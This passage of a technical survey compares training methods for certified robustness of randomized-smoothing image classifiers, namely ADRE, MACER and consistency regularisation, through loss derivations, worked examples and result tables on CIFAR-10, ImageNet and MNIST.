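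Later work kept the idea but changed the statistics. *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (2024) first tests whether a small batch identifies a clear runner-up. If it does, a fresh batch gives separate bounds for the winner and the runner-up. Otherwise, the method uses the one-sided radius. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* keeps the winner and the runner-up separate and pools the minor classes. It then removes the largest classes from the pool until the pool holds no more votes than the runner-up. This typically left three to five groups, so the method divided the error probability by at most five, whereas a plain correction on ImageNet divides it by 1,000. In the paper's experiments with 10,000 noisy copies, bounding every class separately did better than the one-sided radius at large noise levels and worse at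 small ones. The grouped version stayed close to the better of the two.

The one-sided radius is still widely used. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* described it in 2024 as the common choice, and Park and colleagues used it for their baseline in 2026. Feng and colleagues themselves certified their comparison of training methods with CERTIFY alone, so their reported gains are a conservative measure of what a penalty on the runner-up achieves.

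### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

On CIFAR-10, Feng and colleagues trained a 110-layer residual network for 150 epochs with k = 8 and λ at 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. The penalty averaged all eight noisy copies, but the cross-entropy used only one of them, chosen at random. The baseline also trained on one copy, so the penalty was the only difference in the loss. Training with the penalty took more computation because the network processed eight copies of each image instead of one.

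The ImageNet models were ResNet-50s trained for 50 epochs with λ = 0.05 or 0.1 and k = 1. With only one noisy copy, there is no averaging, so the penalty reduces to the logit-gap reward and adds almost no computation.

The table shows certified accuracy in percent for the baseline and then for ADRE. The penalty weight is 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on ImageNet.

| Dataset and noise level | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 2.5 |
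|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | 75 → 78 | 43 → 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | 65 → 67 | 41 → 48 | 23 → 30 | 9 → 17 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 1.0 | 47 → 49 | 34 → 36 | 22 → 22 | 14 → 15 | 10 → 11 | 5 → 5 |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.25 | 67 → 70 | 49 → 57 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.5 | 57 → 61 | 46 → 51 | 37 → 40 | 29 → 30 | 0 | 0 |
| ImageNet, σ = 1.0 | 44 → 48 | 38 → 41 | 33 → 36 | 26 → 30 | 19 → 23 | 15 → 18 |

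On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the penalty raises certified accuracy by 7 points at radius 1.0 and nearly doubles it at radius 1.5. At σ = 1.0 the gain largely disappears. No penalty weight adds more than 2 points at radii of 2.0 or more, which only this noise level can certify. Adversarial training had already reached 38% at radius 1.0 on CIFAR-10 in 2019, so the 30% reached with the penalty was not a record.

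The effect of the penalty weight is erratic. At σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, weights of 0.1 and 0.3 give identical certified accuracies from radius 0.75 upwards, while a weight of 0.2 does worse by 3 points at radius 1.0 and 4 points at radius 1.5. The loss gives no reason to expect a dip at the middle weight, so the cause is probably variation between training runs, which would then be about as large as many of the gains in the table. Such variation could explain the gains of 1 or 2 points at σ = 1.0, but not the gains of 7 and 8 points at σ = 0.5.

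Feng and colleagues may have taken their ImageNet baseline from the paper that Cohen and colleagues published in 2019. Its certified accuracies equal the published ones at every radius that both papers list, whereas the CIFAR-10 baselines differ slightly. Feng and colleagues state that the penalty is the only difference from the baseline on both datasets. But if they reused the ImageNet baseline, the comparison also includes any change in the training recipe, such as label smoothing or the learning-rate schedule. The gain of 3 to 4 points at radius 0 is consistent with this, because the penalty acts most strongly on noisy copies that are already classified correctly and only weakly on misclassified ones.

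Feng and colleagues also ran the full method, which uses every copy in both terms, with eight copies on CIFAR-10 and four on ImageNet. They report even higher certified accuracy at various radii but give no figures.

### The adversarial version

The penalty can also be used in adversarial training. Feng and colleagues add λ · log ẑ_b to the loss that Salman and colleagues' attack maximises, so the attack searches for images near x on which the strongest wrong class also scores highly. They expected such images to be either correctly classified by a small margin or misclassified, possibly by a large one. The network then trains on these images with the ADRE loss.

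The experiments used two attack steps with k = 8 on CIFAR-10 and one step with k = 1 on ImageNet, reusing the same noise at every step to keep the attack stable. Among representative models trained with the same k and attack settings, those trained with the penalty had better certified accuracy curves. This comparison relies on plots of selected models, so it is weaker evidence than the full grid of results for ordinary training.

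## Maximising the certified radius with a capped penalty

ADRE lowers the score of one rival class, which increases the radius indirectly. When Feng and colleagues rewarded the radius directly, training became unstable because the reward ignored the correct label. In the same year, Zhai and colleagues made the direct approach work with MACER (from "maximizing the certified radius"), which rewards the radius only on inputs that the classifier already labels correctly, and only up to a fixed cap.

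### From certified error to a loss

An input counts as an error at radius ε if the smoothed classifier g gives it the wrong label, or gives it the right label with a certified radius R below ε. The two cases never overlap, so the error is a sum:

1{error at ε} = 1{g(x) ≠ y} + 1{g(x) = y and R(x) < ε}.

Both terms jump between 0 and 1 and give gradient descent nothing to follow. Zhai and colleagues therefore replace each term with a surrogate loss, a smoother function that stands in for it, and set three conditions:

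- **Upper bound.** The surrogate is never smaller than the error it replaces, so pushing it down also pushes down a ceiling on the error.
- **Differentiability.** The surrogate has a usable gradient with respect to the network's weights.
- **Numerical stability.** Neither the loss nor its gradient produces enormous or undefined numbers.

Cross-entropy replaces the first term. It meets the first condition only with logarithms to base 2, because a misclassified input can have a score of 0.5, for which the loss is 1 in base 2 but 0.69 with the natural logarithm. Changing the base only scales the loss by a constant factor, which makes little difference in practice.

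For the second term Zhai and colleagues use a hinge loss, which falls in a straight line and then stays at zero:

λ · max{ε + ε̃ − R(x), 0} · 1{g(x) = y}.

Here ε̃ is an extra margin and λ is at least 1/ε̃. If R is below ε, the bracket is larger than ε̃, so λ times the bracket is larger than 1 and the bound holds.

To meet the second condition, they compute the radius from averaged softmax scores with a high inverse temperature β. Let b be the wrong class with the highest averaged score, and let

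ξ̂ = Φ⁻¹(ẑ_y) − Φ⁻¹(ẑ_b),

so that the radius is σξ̂/2. Writing γ for 2(ε + ε̃)/σ gives the complete MACER loss for one input:

−log ẑ_y + (λσ/2) · max{γ − ξ̂, 0} · 1{the averaged scores favour y}.

The target radius ε no longer appears. The hinge reaches zero at ξ̂ = γ, which corresponds to a radius of σγ/2. Zhai and colleagues use γ = 8, so the penalty stops at a radius of 4σ, just above the maximum of about 3.8σ that certification with 100,000 noisy copies can return.

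A single loss also bounds the certified error at many radii. At σ = 0.25 the cap is 1.0, and with λ = 12 the margin ε̃ can be as small as 1/12, so the bound holds at every radius up to 1.0 − 1/12 ≈ 0.917.

Below the cap, each extra unit of radius lowers the loss by λ, whatever the input's current radius. If no input has reached the cap, the average penalty over a batch is λ · (4σ · a − r), where a is the share of inputs classified correctly and r is the ACR computed from averaged scores. At a fixed accuracy, MACER therefore optimises a soft version of the ACR.

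### Exploding gradients near probability 1

The third condition matters because Φ⁻¹ becomes arbitrarily steep near 0 and 1. Its slope at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), where φ is the standard normal density.

| Averaged score ẑ_y | Φ⁻¹(ẑ_y) | Slope of Φ⁻¹ | Slope × (1 − ẑ_y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 5.7 | 0.57 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 38 | 0.38 |
| 0.999 | 3.09 | 297 | 0.30 |
| 0.9999 | 3.72 | 2,500 | 0.25 |
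| 0.99997 | 4.00 | 7,500 | 0.24 |

Without a cap, the slope grows without limit. Zhai and colleagues prove that the hinge keeps it bounded, but their bound is very loose. They use only Φ⁻¹(ẑ_y) ≤ γ, which at γ = 8 allows a slope of about 2 × 10¹⁴. The runner-up's score is at most 1 − ẑ_y, so while the penalty is active, Φ⁻¹(ẑ_y) is at most γ/2 = 4 and the slope is at most about 7,500.

Even the uncapped slope does less harm than it seems to, because the softmax flattens as Φ⁻¹ steepens. With two classes, the softmax slope β·s·(1 − s), averaged over the copies, is at most β · (1 − ẑ_y). The gradient that the logits receive from the correct class's term is therefore at most β times the last column of the table, which shrinks as the score approaches 1.

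In single precision, a score above about 0.99999997 rounds to exactly 1, and at β = 16 a logit gap of 1.1 is enough to cause this. Φ⁻¹ and its slope are then infinite. Multiplying that infinite slope by a softmax slope of zero gives an undefined value, which can ruin the whole training step. Such inputs lie beyond the cap, where the hinge penalty is zero, so a program can leave them out.

### The algorithm

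Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of n images with their labels.
2. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to make k noisy copies of each image.
3. Run the network on all nk copies and average the softmax scores over the copies of each image.
4. Collect in a set G the images whose highest averaged score belongs to the correct class.
5. For each image in G, find the wrong class with the highest averaged score.
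6. For each image in G, compute ξ̂ from the two averaged scores.
7. Update the weights with one gradient step on the average cross-entropy over all n images plus λσ/(2n) times the sum of max{γ − ξ̂, 0} over G.

The large β applies only to the penalty, so the same logits give two averages, one at β = 1 for the cross-entropy and one at β = 16 for ξ̂. Step 7 divides the penalty by n rather than by the size of G, so the penalty has little total weight early in training, when the network labels few noisy images correctly.

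Unlike adversarial training, the algorithm has no inner loop that searches for perturbations.

### One input in numbers

The table uses an invented two-class input with four noisy copies at σ = 0.25, λ = 12, γ = 8 and β = 16. The logit gap is the correct class's logit minus the other class's. The last two columns show how strongly each part of the loss pushes that gap up.

| Copy | Logit gap | Score at β = 1 | Score at β = 16 | Push from cross-entropy | Push from the penalty |
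|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.622 | 0.9997 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.574 | 0.992 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.550 | 0.961 | 0.11 | 1.70 |
| 4 | −0.05 | 0.488 | 0.310 | 0.11 | 9.64 |

The scores at β = 1 average 0.559, which gives a cross-entropy of 0.58. At β = 16 they average 0.816, so ξ̂ = 2 · 0.90 = 1.80 and the radius is 0.22. The penalty is 1.5 · (8 − 1.80) = 9.30, and the total loss is 9.89. The cross-entropy gradient is spread about equally over all four copies, while 82% of the penalty gradient falls on the fourth, the only copy the classifier gets wrong.

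Now suppose that copies 2 and 3 have gaps of −0.30 and −0.20 instead. The average at β = 16 falls to 0.339, so the input drops out of G and the penalty disappears. The loss is now 0.70, all of it cross-entropy, which is 14 times smaller than before even though the classifier is worse on this input. The total push on the logits falls from 12.1 to 0.5.

Misclassified inputs therefore receive no gradient from the penalty, and only the cross-entropy can correct them. The penalty also jumps from zero to about 4λσ, or 12 at these settings, at the decision boundary, because an input that has just become correct has a radius near zero. Gradient descent does not respond to this jump, because the indicator has no gradient. But the four or sixteen noisy copies change at every training step, so a borderline input moves in and out of G and receives a large gradient on some steps and almost none on others.

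### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

On CIFAR-10, Zhai and colleagues trained the usual 110-layer residual network for 440 epochs with k = 16, β = 16 and γ = 8. They set λ separately for each noise level. At σ = 1, they started with λ = 0 and raised it to 12 after the learning rate dropped. For adversarial training, they took the model with the highest ACR at each noise level from the hundreds Salman and colleagues released. The table gives certified accuracy in percent.

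| Noise level | Training | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Gaussian | 75 | 43 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.416 |
| 0.25 | Adversarial | 74 | 57 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.538 |
| 0.25 | MACER | 81 | 59 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.556 |
| 0.5 | Gaussian | 65 | 41 | 23 | 9 | 0 | 0.491 |
| 0.5 | Adversarial | 50 | 44 | 38 | 29 | 0 | 0.709 |
| 0.5 | MACER | 66 | 53 | 38 | 19 | 0 | 0.726 |
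| 1.0 | Gaussian | 47 | 34 | 21 | 14 | 5 | 0.458 |
| 1.0 | Adversarial | 45 | 38 | 32 | 25 | 19 | 0.787 |
| 1.0 | MACER | 45 | 38 | 32 | 25 | 18 | 0.792 |

MACER beats Gaussian training by a wide margin at most radii and has the highest ACR at every noise level. Its advantage over adversarial training comes from small radii. At σ = 0.5, it is 16 points ahead of adversarial training at radius 0, level at 1.0 and 10 points behind at 1.5.

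The ImageNet results show the same crossing. These models were ResNet-50s with 120 epochs of training and only two noisy copies per image.

| Noise level | Training | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 2.5 | Radius 3.0 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Gaussian | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.470 |
| 0.25 | Adversarial | 65 | 56 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.528 |
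| 0.25 | MACER | 68 | 57 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.544 |
| 0.5 | Gaussian | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.720 |
| 0.5 | Adversarial | 54 | 49 | 43 | 37 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.815 |
| 0.5 | MACER | 64 | 53 | 43 | 31 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.831 |
| 1.0 | Gaussian | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 15 | 12 | 0.863 |
| 1.0 | Adversarial | 40 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 27 | 25 | 20 | 1.003 |
| 1.0 | MACER | 48 | 43 | 36 | 30 | 25 | 18 | 14 | 1.008 |

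At σ = 1, MACER and adversarial training have almost equal ACRs. MACER certifies only 14% of images at radius 3.0, against 20% for adversarial training and 12% for Gaussian training, but it makes up for this with a gain of 8 points over adversarial training at radius 0.

The small number of copies probably explains this. At β = 16 a score is close to 0 or 1 unless the copy lies near the decision boundary, so when all copies vote correctly the averaged score is often already past the cap. An input with a vote probability of 0.99 has a certified radius of only 2.3σ, yet all its copies vote correctly on 85% of training steps with 16 copies and on 98% with two. The penalty is therefore zero or close to it on most steps for the inputs that could reach a large radius. Adversarial training has less of this problem because it searches for nearby images on which the lead is smaller.

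### How much the penalty adds, and at what cost

The fairest baseline for the penalty is the same recipe with λ = 0, which reached an ACR of 0.488 at σ = 0.25 and 0.515 at σ = 0.5. The penalty therefore accounts for about half of MACER's gain over Gaussian training at σ = 0.25 and about nine tenths at σ = 0.5.

At σ = 0.5, raising λ from 0 to 4 increased the ACR to 0.726. Certified accuracy at radius 1.5 rose from 6% to 19%, while accuracy at radius 0 fell from 69% to 66%. At λ = 16, accuracy at radius 0 fell further to 60%, and the ACR dropped slightly to 0.711.

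The cap γ has a similar effect. With λ = 12 at σ = 0.5, the results were:

| γ | Cap on the radius | Radius 0 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 70% | 23% | 6% | 0.549 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 68% | 34% | 15% | 0.676 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 60% | 38% | 23% | 0.712 |
| 12 | 3.0 | 56% | 38% | 26% | 0.712 |
| 14 | 3.5 | 51% | 33% | 22% | 0.634 |
| 16 | 4.0 | 57% | 34% | 24% | 0.695 |

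A low cap stops the penalty from rewarding large radii. Raising γ from 8 to 12 adds 3 points at radius 1.5, even though both caps exceed the certification limit of 1.9. A possible reason is that the 16-copy estimate often overshoots, so a higher cap keeps the penalty active on more steps. The runs at γ = 14 and 16 were worse but did not collapse, which suggests that the network can learn without a tight cap as long as the gradient contains no undefined numbers.

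To compare training times, Zhai and colleagues ran all three methods at σ = 0.25 on the same machine, using one graphics card for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet.

| Dataset | Gaussian | Adversarial | MACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.3 hours | 82.9 hours | 61.6 hours |
| ImageNet | 53.9 hours | 193.1 hours | 117.9 hours |

On ImageNet, MACER takes 39% less time than adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, a shorter run of 150 epochs took 21 hours and gave an ACR of 0.531 at σ = 0.25 and 0.712 at σ = 0.5, about the same as adversarial training's 0.538 and 0.709. Zhai and colleagues call this four times faster and list 82.9 hours for adversarial training at both noise levels. But the adversarial model used eight noisy copies at σ = 0.25 and two at σ = 0.5, so its true training time at σ = 0.5 was probably much shorter.

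Measurements in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, by Jongheon Jeong and Jinwoo Shin, support this. On a different graphics card at σ = 0.5, training took 23.1 hours with the best adversarial configuration, 14.1 hours with MACER and 4.6 hours with Gaussian training. MACER also needed 9.4 GB of memory, about three times as much as either of the others.

*Et Tu Certifications* (2023) summarises MACER as raising ACR by 10–20% while taking more than ten times as long to train. Zhai and colleagues' figures don't match that summary on either dataset. On ImageNet, MACER raised ACR by 15–17% over Gaussian training, but training time only about doubled. On CIFAR-10, the reported gain was 34–73%, and training took 47 times as long.

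### The full CIFAR-10 test set

The CIFAR-10 gains shrank when Jeong and Shin re-certified the released MACER models. They traced the difference from the published figures to MACER's code, which by default evaluated 500 consecutive test images instead of all 10,000. The table compares the ACRs.

| Noise level | MACER, 500 images | MACER, full test set | Best adversarial model, full test set | Gaussian, full test set |
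|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.556 | 0.531 | 0.544 | 0.424 |
| 0.5 | 0.726 | 0.691 | 0.717 | 0.525 |
| 1.0 | 0.792 | 0.744 | 0.785 | 0.542 |

On the full test set, MACER falls behind the best adversarial model at every noise level. It still clearly beats Gaussian training, but its gain at σ = 1 is 37%, compared with 73% in the original comparison, partly because the Gaussian baseline also scored higher this time. Against adversarial training with the same configuration at every noise level, MACER still leads at σ = 1, by 0.744 to 0.682, and is level at σ = 0.5.

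Chance is enough to explain the drop. Judging by the certified accuracy curves, an ACR measured on 500 images has a standard error of about 0.016 at σ = 0.25, 0.03 at σ = 0.5 and 0.05 at σ = 1. The three drops are between 1 and 1.6 standard errors. They all go the same way probably because the same images happened to favour all three models. MACER's original lead over adversarial training was 0.018, 0.017 and 0.005, so 500 images could hardly have established it.

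Sun and colleagues obtained similar figures in 2024. MACER reached 0.529, 0.680 and 0.760 at the three noise levels, against 0.544, 0.684 and 0.790 for adversarial training. Their Gaussian baseline used four noisy copies per image and reached 0.486 at σ = 0.25, so MACER's gain there was only 9%. At σ = 1, MACER's accuracy at radius 0 was 39.5%, 12 points below Gaussian training, but at radius 2.0 it certified 18.6% of images, against 6.0% for Gaussian training. Neither group included MACER in its ImageNet comparison, so MACER's ImageNet figures have had no similar check.

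The result was even less favourable to MACER on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. At σ = 1, Zhai and colleagues had reported an ACR of 1.520 for MACER and 1.417 for Gaussian training. When Jeong and Shin retrained both, they had to cut λ from 16 to 6 for MACER to train successfully. Over five runs, MACER averaged 1.595, better than the original figure, but Gaussian training averaged 1.618.

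## Making noisy predictions agree with their average

MACER estimates a certified radius from averaged softmax scores and trains the network to enlarge it. Jeong and Shin's *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* instead penalises a network whenever its predictions on noisy copies of the same image disagree, and leaves the radius out of the loss. Semi-supervised learning already used such penalties, often on unlabelled images.

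The simplest form of the penalty compares each of k noisy copies with the noise-averaged output ẑ(x):

−(1/k) · Σⱼ Σ_c ẑ_c(x) · log z_c(x + εⱼ).

This penalty is a cross-entropy whose target is the network's own averaged output instead of the correct label. Training adds it to the usual cross-entropy loss on the noisy copies, which still uses the label.

### Why agreement is enough

The argument starts from the same split of the error as MACER, into wrong labels and correct labels with a certified radius below ε. The ordinary cross-entropy deals with the first kind of error. For the second, Jeong and Shin drop the condition that the label is correct. This can only enlarge the set of inputs, so the share of inputs with a short radius, right or wrong, is an upper bound. By the one-sided formula, these are the inputs for which

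p_A < Φ(ε/σ).

At σ = 0.5 and ε = 1.0, for example, the threshold is Φ(2) = 0.977.

If the network gives every noisy copy of an input exactly the same scores, all copies receive the same label, so p_A is 1 and the input stays above the threshold for every ε. Perfect agreement therefore gives the largest radius that the certification budget allows.

The scores can be modest, and averaging them then badly understates the radius, as with the steady input that scored 0.6 on every copy. Jeong and Shin argue that adversarial training and MACER exclude many good networks because both replace votes with scores, which pushes confidence towards 1.

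### Divergence and entropy

Adding and subtracting log ẑ_c splits the penalty into two parts. For a single noisy copy,

−Σ_c ẑ_c · log z_c(x + εⱼ) = Σ_c ẑ_c · log(ẑ_c / z_c(x + εⱼ)) − Σ_c ẑ_c · log ẑ_c.

The first part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the average and the copy, which is zero when the two are identical and grows as they differ more. The second part is the entropy of the averaged output, which measures how evenly the score is spread over the classes. Entropy is zero when one class has the whole score and largest when all classes have equal scores, where it equals log 10 ≈ 2.30 for ten classes.

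Take two noisy copies with scores (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), whose average is (0.7, 0.3). The cross-entropy is 0.765 for the first copy and 0.693 for the second, so the penalty is 0.729 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The divergences are 0.154 and 0.082, with a mean of 0.118, and the entropy of (0.7, 0.3) is 0.611. The two parts add up:

0.729 = 0.118 + 0.611.

The divergence can also be computed from the gap between the average of the copies' losses and the loss of their average prediction. For any class c, the average of the losses exceeds the loss of the average by an amount that depends on how much the copies' scores for c vary. The divergence is the average of this gap over all classes, weighted by ẑ_c. In the example, the gap is 0.043 for the first class and 0.294 for the second, so the divergence is 0.7 · 0.043 + 0.3 · 0.294 = 0.118.

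In the published version of the method, each part has its own weight:

λ · (mean divergence) + η · (entropy of the averaged output).

Setting λ = η gives back the plain cross-entropy. Jeong and Shin fix η at 0.5 in nearly all experiments and adjust only λ, which affected the tradeoff between accuracy and robustness more. The table shows both versions for several invented pairs of noisy copies.

| Scores of the two copies | Divergence | Entropy | Plain sum | λ = 10, η = 0.5 |
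|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.118 | 0.611 | 0.729 | 1.49 |
| (0.7, 0.3) twice | 0 | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0.31 |
| (0.99, 0.01) twice | 0 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.03 |
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.49) | 0.359 | 0.562 | 0.921 | 3.87 |
| (0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.55) | 0.005 | 0.693 | 0.698 | 0.40 |

The last two rows show that agreement in scores differs from agreement in votes. The copies with scores of 0.99 and 0.51 both vote for the first class, yet they receive the largest penalty in the table. The copies with scores of 0.55 and 0.45 vote for different classes, which is the worst case for the radius, but their penalty is almost ten times smaller.

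A conference reviewer raised this gap, noting that networks with different cross-entropies can have the same vote probability. Jeong and Shin reply in the published paper that the loss is calibrated, meaning that any network minimising it also minimises the probability that a noisy copy votes against the winner. This holds at the minimum, but doesn't guarantee that every step towards a lower penalty also raises p_A.

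### Training without the entropy term

A network's predictions can agree perfectly if it gives every class the same score on every noisy copy of the input. The divergence is then zero, so a penalty on the divergence alone doesn't discourage this solution. The entropy term penalizes it because equal scores have the highest possible entropy.

Jeong and Shin tested two penalties without an entropy term on MNIST at σ = 1: the divergence alone, and the squared distance between the scores of two noisy copies. They found that both often pushed predictions too close to equal scores when λ was large. The table gives the ACR, which was 1.620 for Gaussian training.

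| Penalty | λ = 5 | λ = 20 | λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 1.732 | 1.677 | 1.603 |
| Divergence only | 1.729 | 1.713 | 1.707 |
| Divergence and entropy | 1.740 | 1.720 | 0.456 |

At λ = 5 and λ = 20, the entropy term adds only about 0.01 to the ACR, while the divergence alone accounts for over 90% of the gain over Gaussian training. At λ = 50, the network trained without the entropy term labels 93.4% of the digits correctly, compared with 15.2% for the network trained with it. Jeong and Shin credit the full penalty with greater robustness to the choice of λ, but in this comparison it is less robust at high weights. These are single runs on an easy dataset, so they are weak evidence of how much the entropy term matters on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

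### The missing label

The penalty does not use the correct label. If the correct class in the worked example is the second one, the penalty is still 0.729, and reducing it still makes the copies agree on the first class. So on hard inputs the penalty can strengthen the wrong answer. MACER avoids this by switching its penalty off for misclassified inputs. Consistency regularisation relies on the ordinary cross-entropy to push predictions towards the correct label.

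Whether the cross-entropy outweighs the entropy term depends on the entropy term's weight, η. Consider an input with two classes whose noisy copies all give the correct class the same score s. The divergence is zero, so the loss is −log s plus η times the entropy. The first term always pushes s up. The entropy term pushes s down when s is below 0.5, but it can only overcome the first term if η exceeds about 3.6. With η = 0.5, the score always rises. With η = 5, any score between 0.08 and 0.37 drifts down to 0.08, where the network gives the wrong class 92% confidence.

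An earlier version of the paper used the plain cross-entropy form, in which the entropy has the full weight λ. Training succeeded on CIFAR-10 even at λ = 20, so a single input gets stuck less easily than the example suggests. The network uses the same weights for every image, so what it learns from other images can correct its prediction on a misclassified one.

On MNIST at σ = 1, that version failed at λ = 40. Its certified accuracy was 11.3% at every radius up to 2.5, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. Its ACR was 0.432, which is 11.3% of the maximum radius of 3.8. These figures fit a network that gives every image the same label whatever the noise. That label was probably 1, since the digit 1 makes up 11.35% of the MNIST test images.

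A rough calculation shows why the loss allows this. Suppose the network ignores the image and always outputs the same scores, with nearly all the weight on one digit. The best such network has a cross-entropy of about 7.3 and a weighted penalty of about 1.0 at λ = 40, for a total of 8.3. To do better, a network that has learned to read digits must keep its unweighted penalty below about 0.2 nats per image, which is difficult under strong noise.

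The published version, with η = 0.5, degrades more gradually. The table gives certified accuracy in percent on MNIST at σ = 1.

| λ | Radius 0 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.3 | 79.8 | 32.5 | 2.4 | 1.619 |
| 1 | 96.0 | 81.1 | 39.2 | 4.2 | 1.714 |
| 5 | 95.0 | 79.9 | 41.9 | 5.4 | 1.740 |
| 20 | 93.0 | 77.1 | 42.1 | 6.7 | 1.720 |
| 25 | 73.2 | 53.9 | 27.4 | 6.5 | 1.226 |
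| 30 | 44.9 | 33.7 | 17.1 | 10.6 | 0.846 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 13.8 | 11.8 | 9.8 | 0.456 |

Between λ = 1 and λ = 20 the ACR hardly changes, while accuracy at radius 0 falls by 3 points and certified accuracy at radius 3.0 rises by 2.5. The network then collapses between λ = 20 and λ = 30. Jeong and Shin describe the limit, where radii are maximal and accuracy is near chance, as desirable for a setting that trades accuracy against robustness. This fairly describes the two ends of the scale, but the collapse makes λ hard to use as such a setting in that range.

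### Agreeing with the clean prediction

An older method also asks for agreement, but with a different target. Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, trained networks with

L(z(x), y) + λ · L(z(x + ε), z(x)),

where L is the cross-entropy and its second argument is the target. The first term teaches the network to label the clean image x, and the second makes the prediction for a noisy copy match the prediction for the clean image. They took this idea, called stability training, from earlier work on image classifiers that had to cope with noisy inputs. The label reaches the noisy copies only through the clean prediction.

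Li and colleagues used a weaker certificate than the one in Cohen and colleagues' later theorem. With a small convolutional network, they certified 65.6% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.14, with 80.5% accuracy on clean images. Based on plotted curves, they also stated that stability training generally works better than Gaussian training.

Jeong and Shin found no such advantage on CIFAR-10. They tried five weights from 1 to 20 at each noise level and kept the best. Stability training's ACR was 0.421 at σ = 0.25, 0.521 at σ = 0.5 and 0.526 at σ = 1, against 0.424, 0.525 and 0.542 for Gaussian training. At weights of 5 or more, every network had about 10% accuracy at all radii. On MNIST, stability training helped a little, averaging 1.634 over five runs at σ = 1, against 1.618 for Gaussian training.

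Their explanation is that stability training requires good predictions on both x and x + ε, which is harder than good predictions on noisy images alone. Clean and noisy images differ so much that Cohen and colleagues described the two distributions as having virtually disjoint support, meaning that almost no image is likely under both. Certification runs the network only on noisy images, so capacity used on clean ones doesn't help. Consistency regularisation trains only on noisy images. The accuracy at σ = 0.25 is consistent with this explanation, since stability training labelled 72.3% of images correctly at radius 0, compared with 76.6% for Gaussian training.

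But *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reached the opposite conclusion on the same dataset at σ = 0.25. Its experiments separated the effects of architecture, training schedule and loss. On a 110-layer residual network, a better schedule raised certified accuracy by 2 to 3 points at most radii. Switching from Gaussian to stability training then lowered clean accuracy by roughly 3 points but greatly increased robustness at larger radii. Stability training still helped on a wider network.

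The difference may come from the entropy term. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* used the divergence from the clean prediction, with a weight of 6. Jeong and Shin used the cross-entropy, which equals the same divergence plus the entropy of the clean prediction. Their networks collapsed at a weight of 5, as networks trained with the plain form of consistency regularisation did on MNIST at a weight of 40. If the entropy caused the collapse, it limited them to weights too low for stability training to have much effect. This is a guess, because they did not test the divergence form, and the networks and schedules also differed. Their negative result shows that the cross-entropy form of stability training fails on CIFAR-10, but not that the clean prediction is a bad target.

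### Results on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, Jeong and Shin trained the usual 110-layer residual network for 150 epochs with two noisy copies per image and certified the full test set. The adversarial models are again the best that Salman and colleagues released at each noise level. The table gives certified accuracy in percent, with λ = 20 at σ = 0.25 and λ = 10 at the other noise levels.

| Noise level | Training | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | ACR |
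|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Gaussian | 76.6 | 42.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.424 |
| 0.25 | Adversarial | 73.4 | 57.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.544 |
| 0.25 | Consistency | 75.8 | 58.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.552 |
| 0.5 | Gaussian | 65.7 | 42.8 | 22.0 | 8.3 | 0 | 0.525 |
| 0.5 | Adversarial | 53.1 | 44.9 | 37.2 | 29.1 | 0 | 0.717 |
| 0.5 | Consistency | 64.3 | 50.6 | 36.2 | 22.8 | 0 | 0.720 |
| 1.0 | Gaussian | 47.2 | 34.0 | 21.6 | 14.0 | 10.0 | 0.542 |
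| 1.0 | Adversarial | 45.6 | 38.0 | 30.9 | 24.1 | 17.7 | 0.785 |
| 1.0 | Consistency | 46.3 | 38.1 | 30.0 | 22.9 | 16.6 | 0.756 |

Compared with Gaussian training, the penalty raises the ACR by 30% at σ = 0.25 and by almost 40% at the two higher noise levels. It lowers accuracy at radius 0 by about 1 point. At σ = 0.5 it raises accuracy by 14 points at both radius 1.0 and radius 1.5. With 10,000 test images, sampling error is far too small to explain these gains. The ACR is also higher than MACER's at every noise level.

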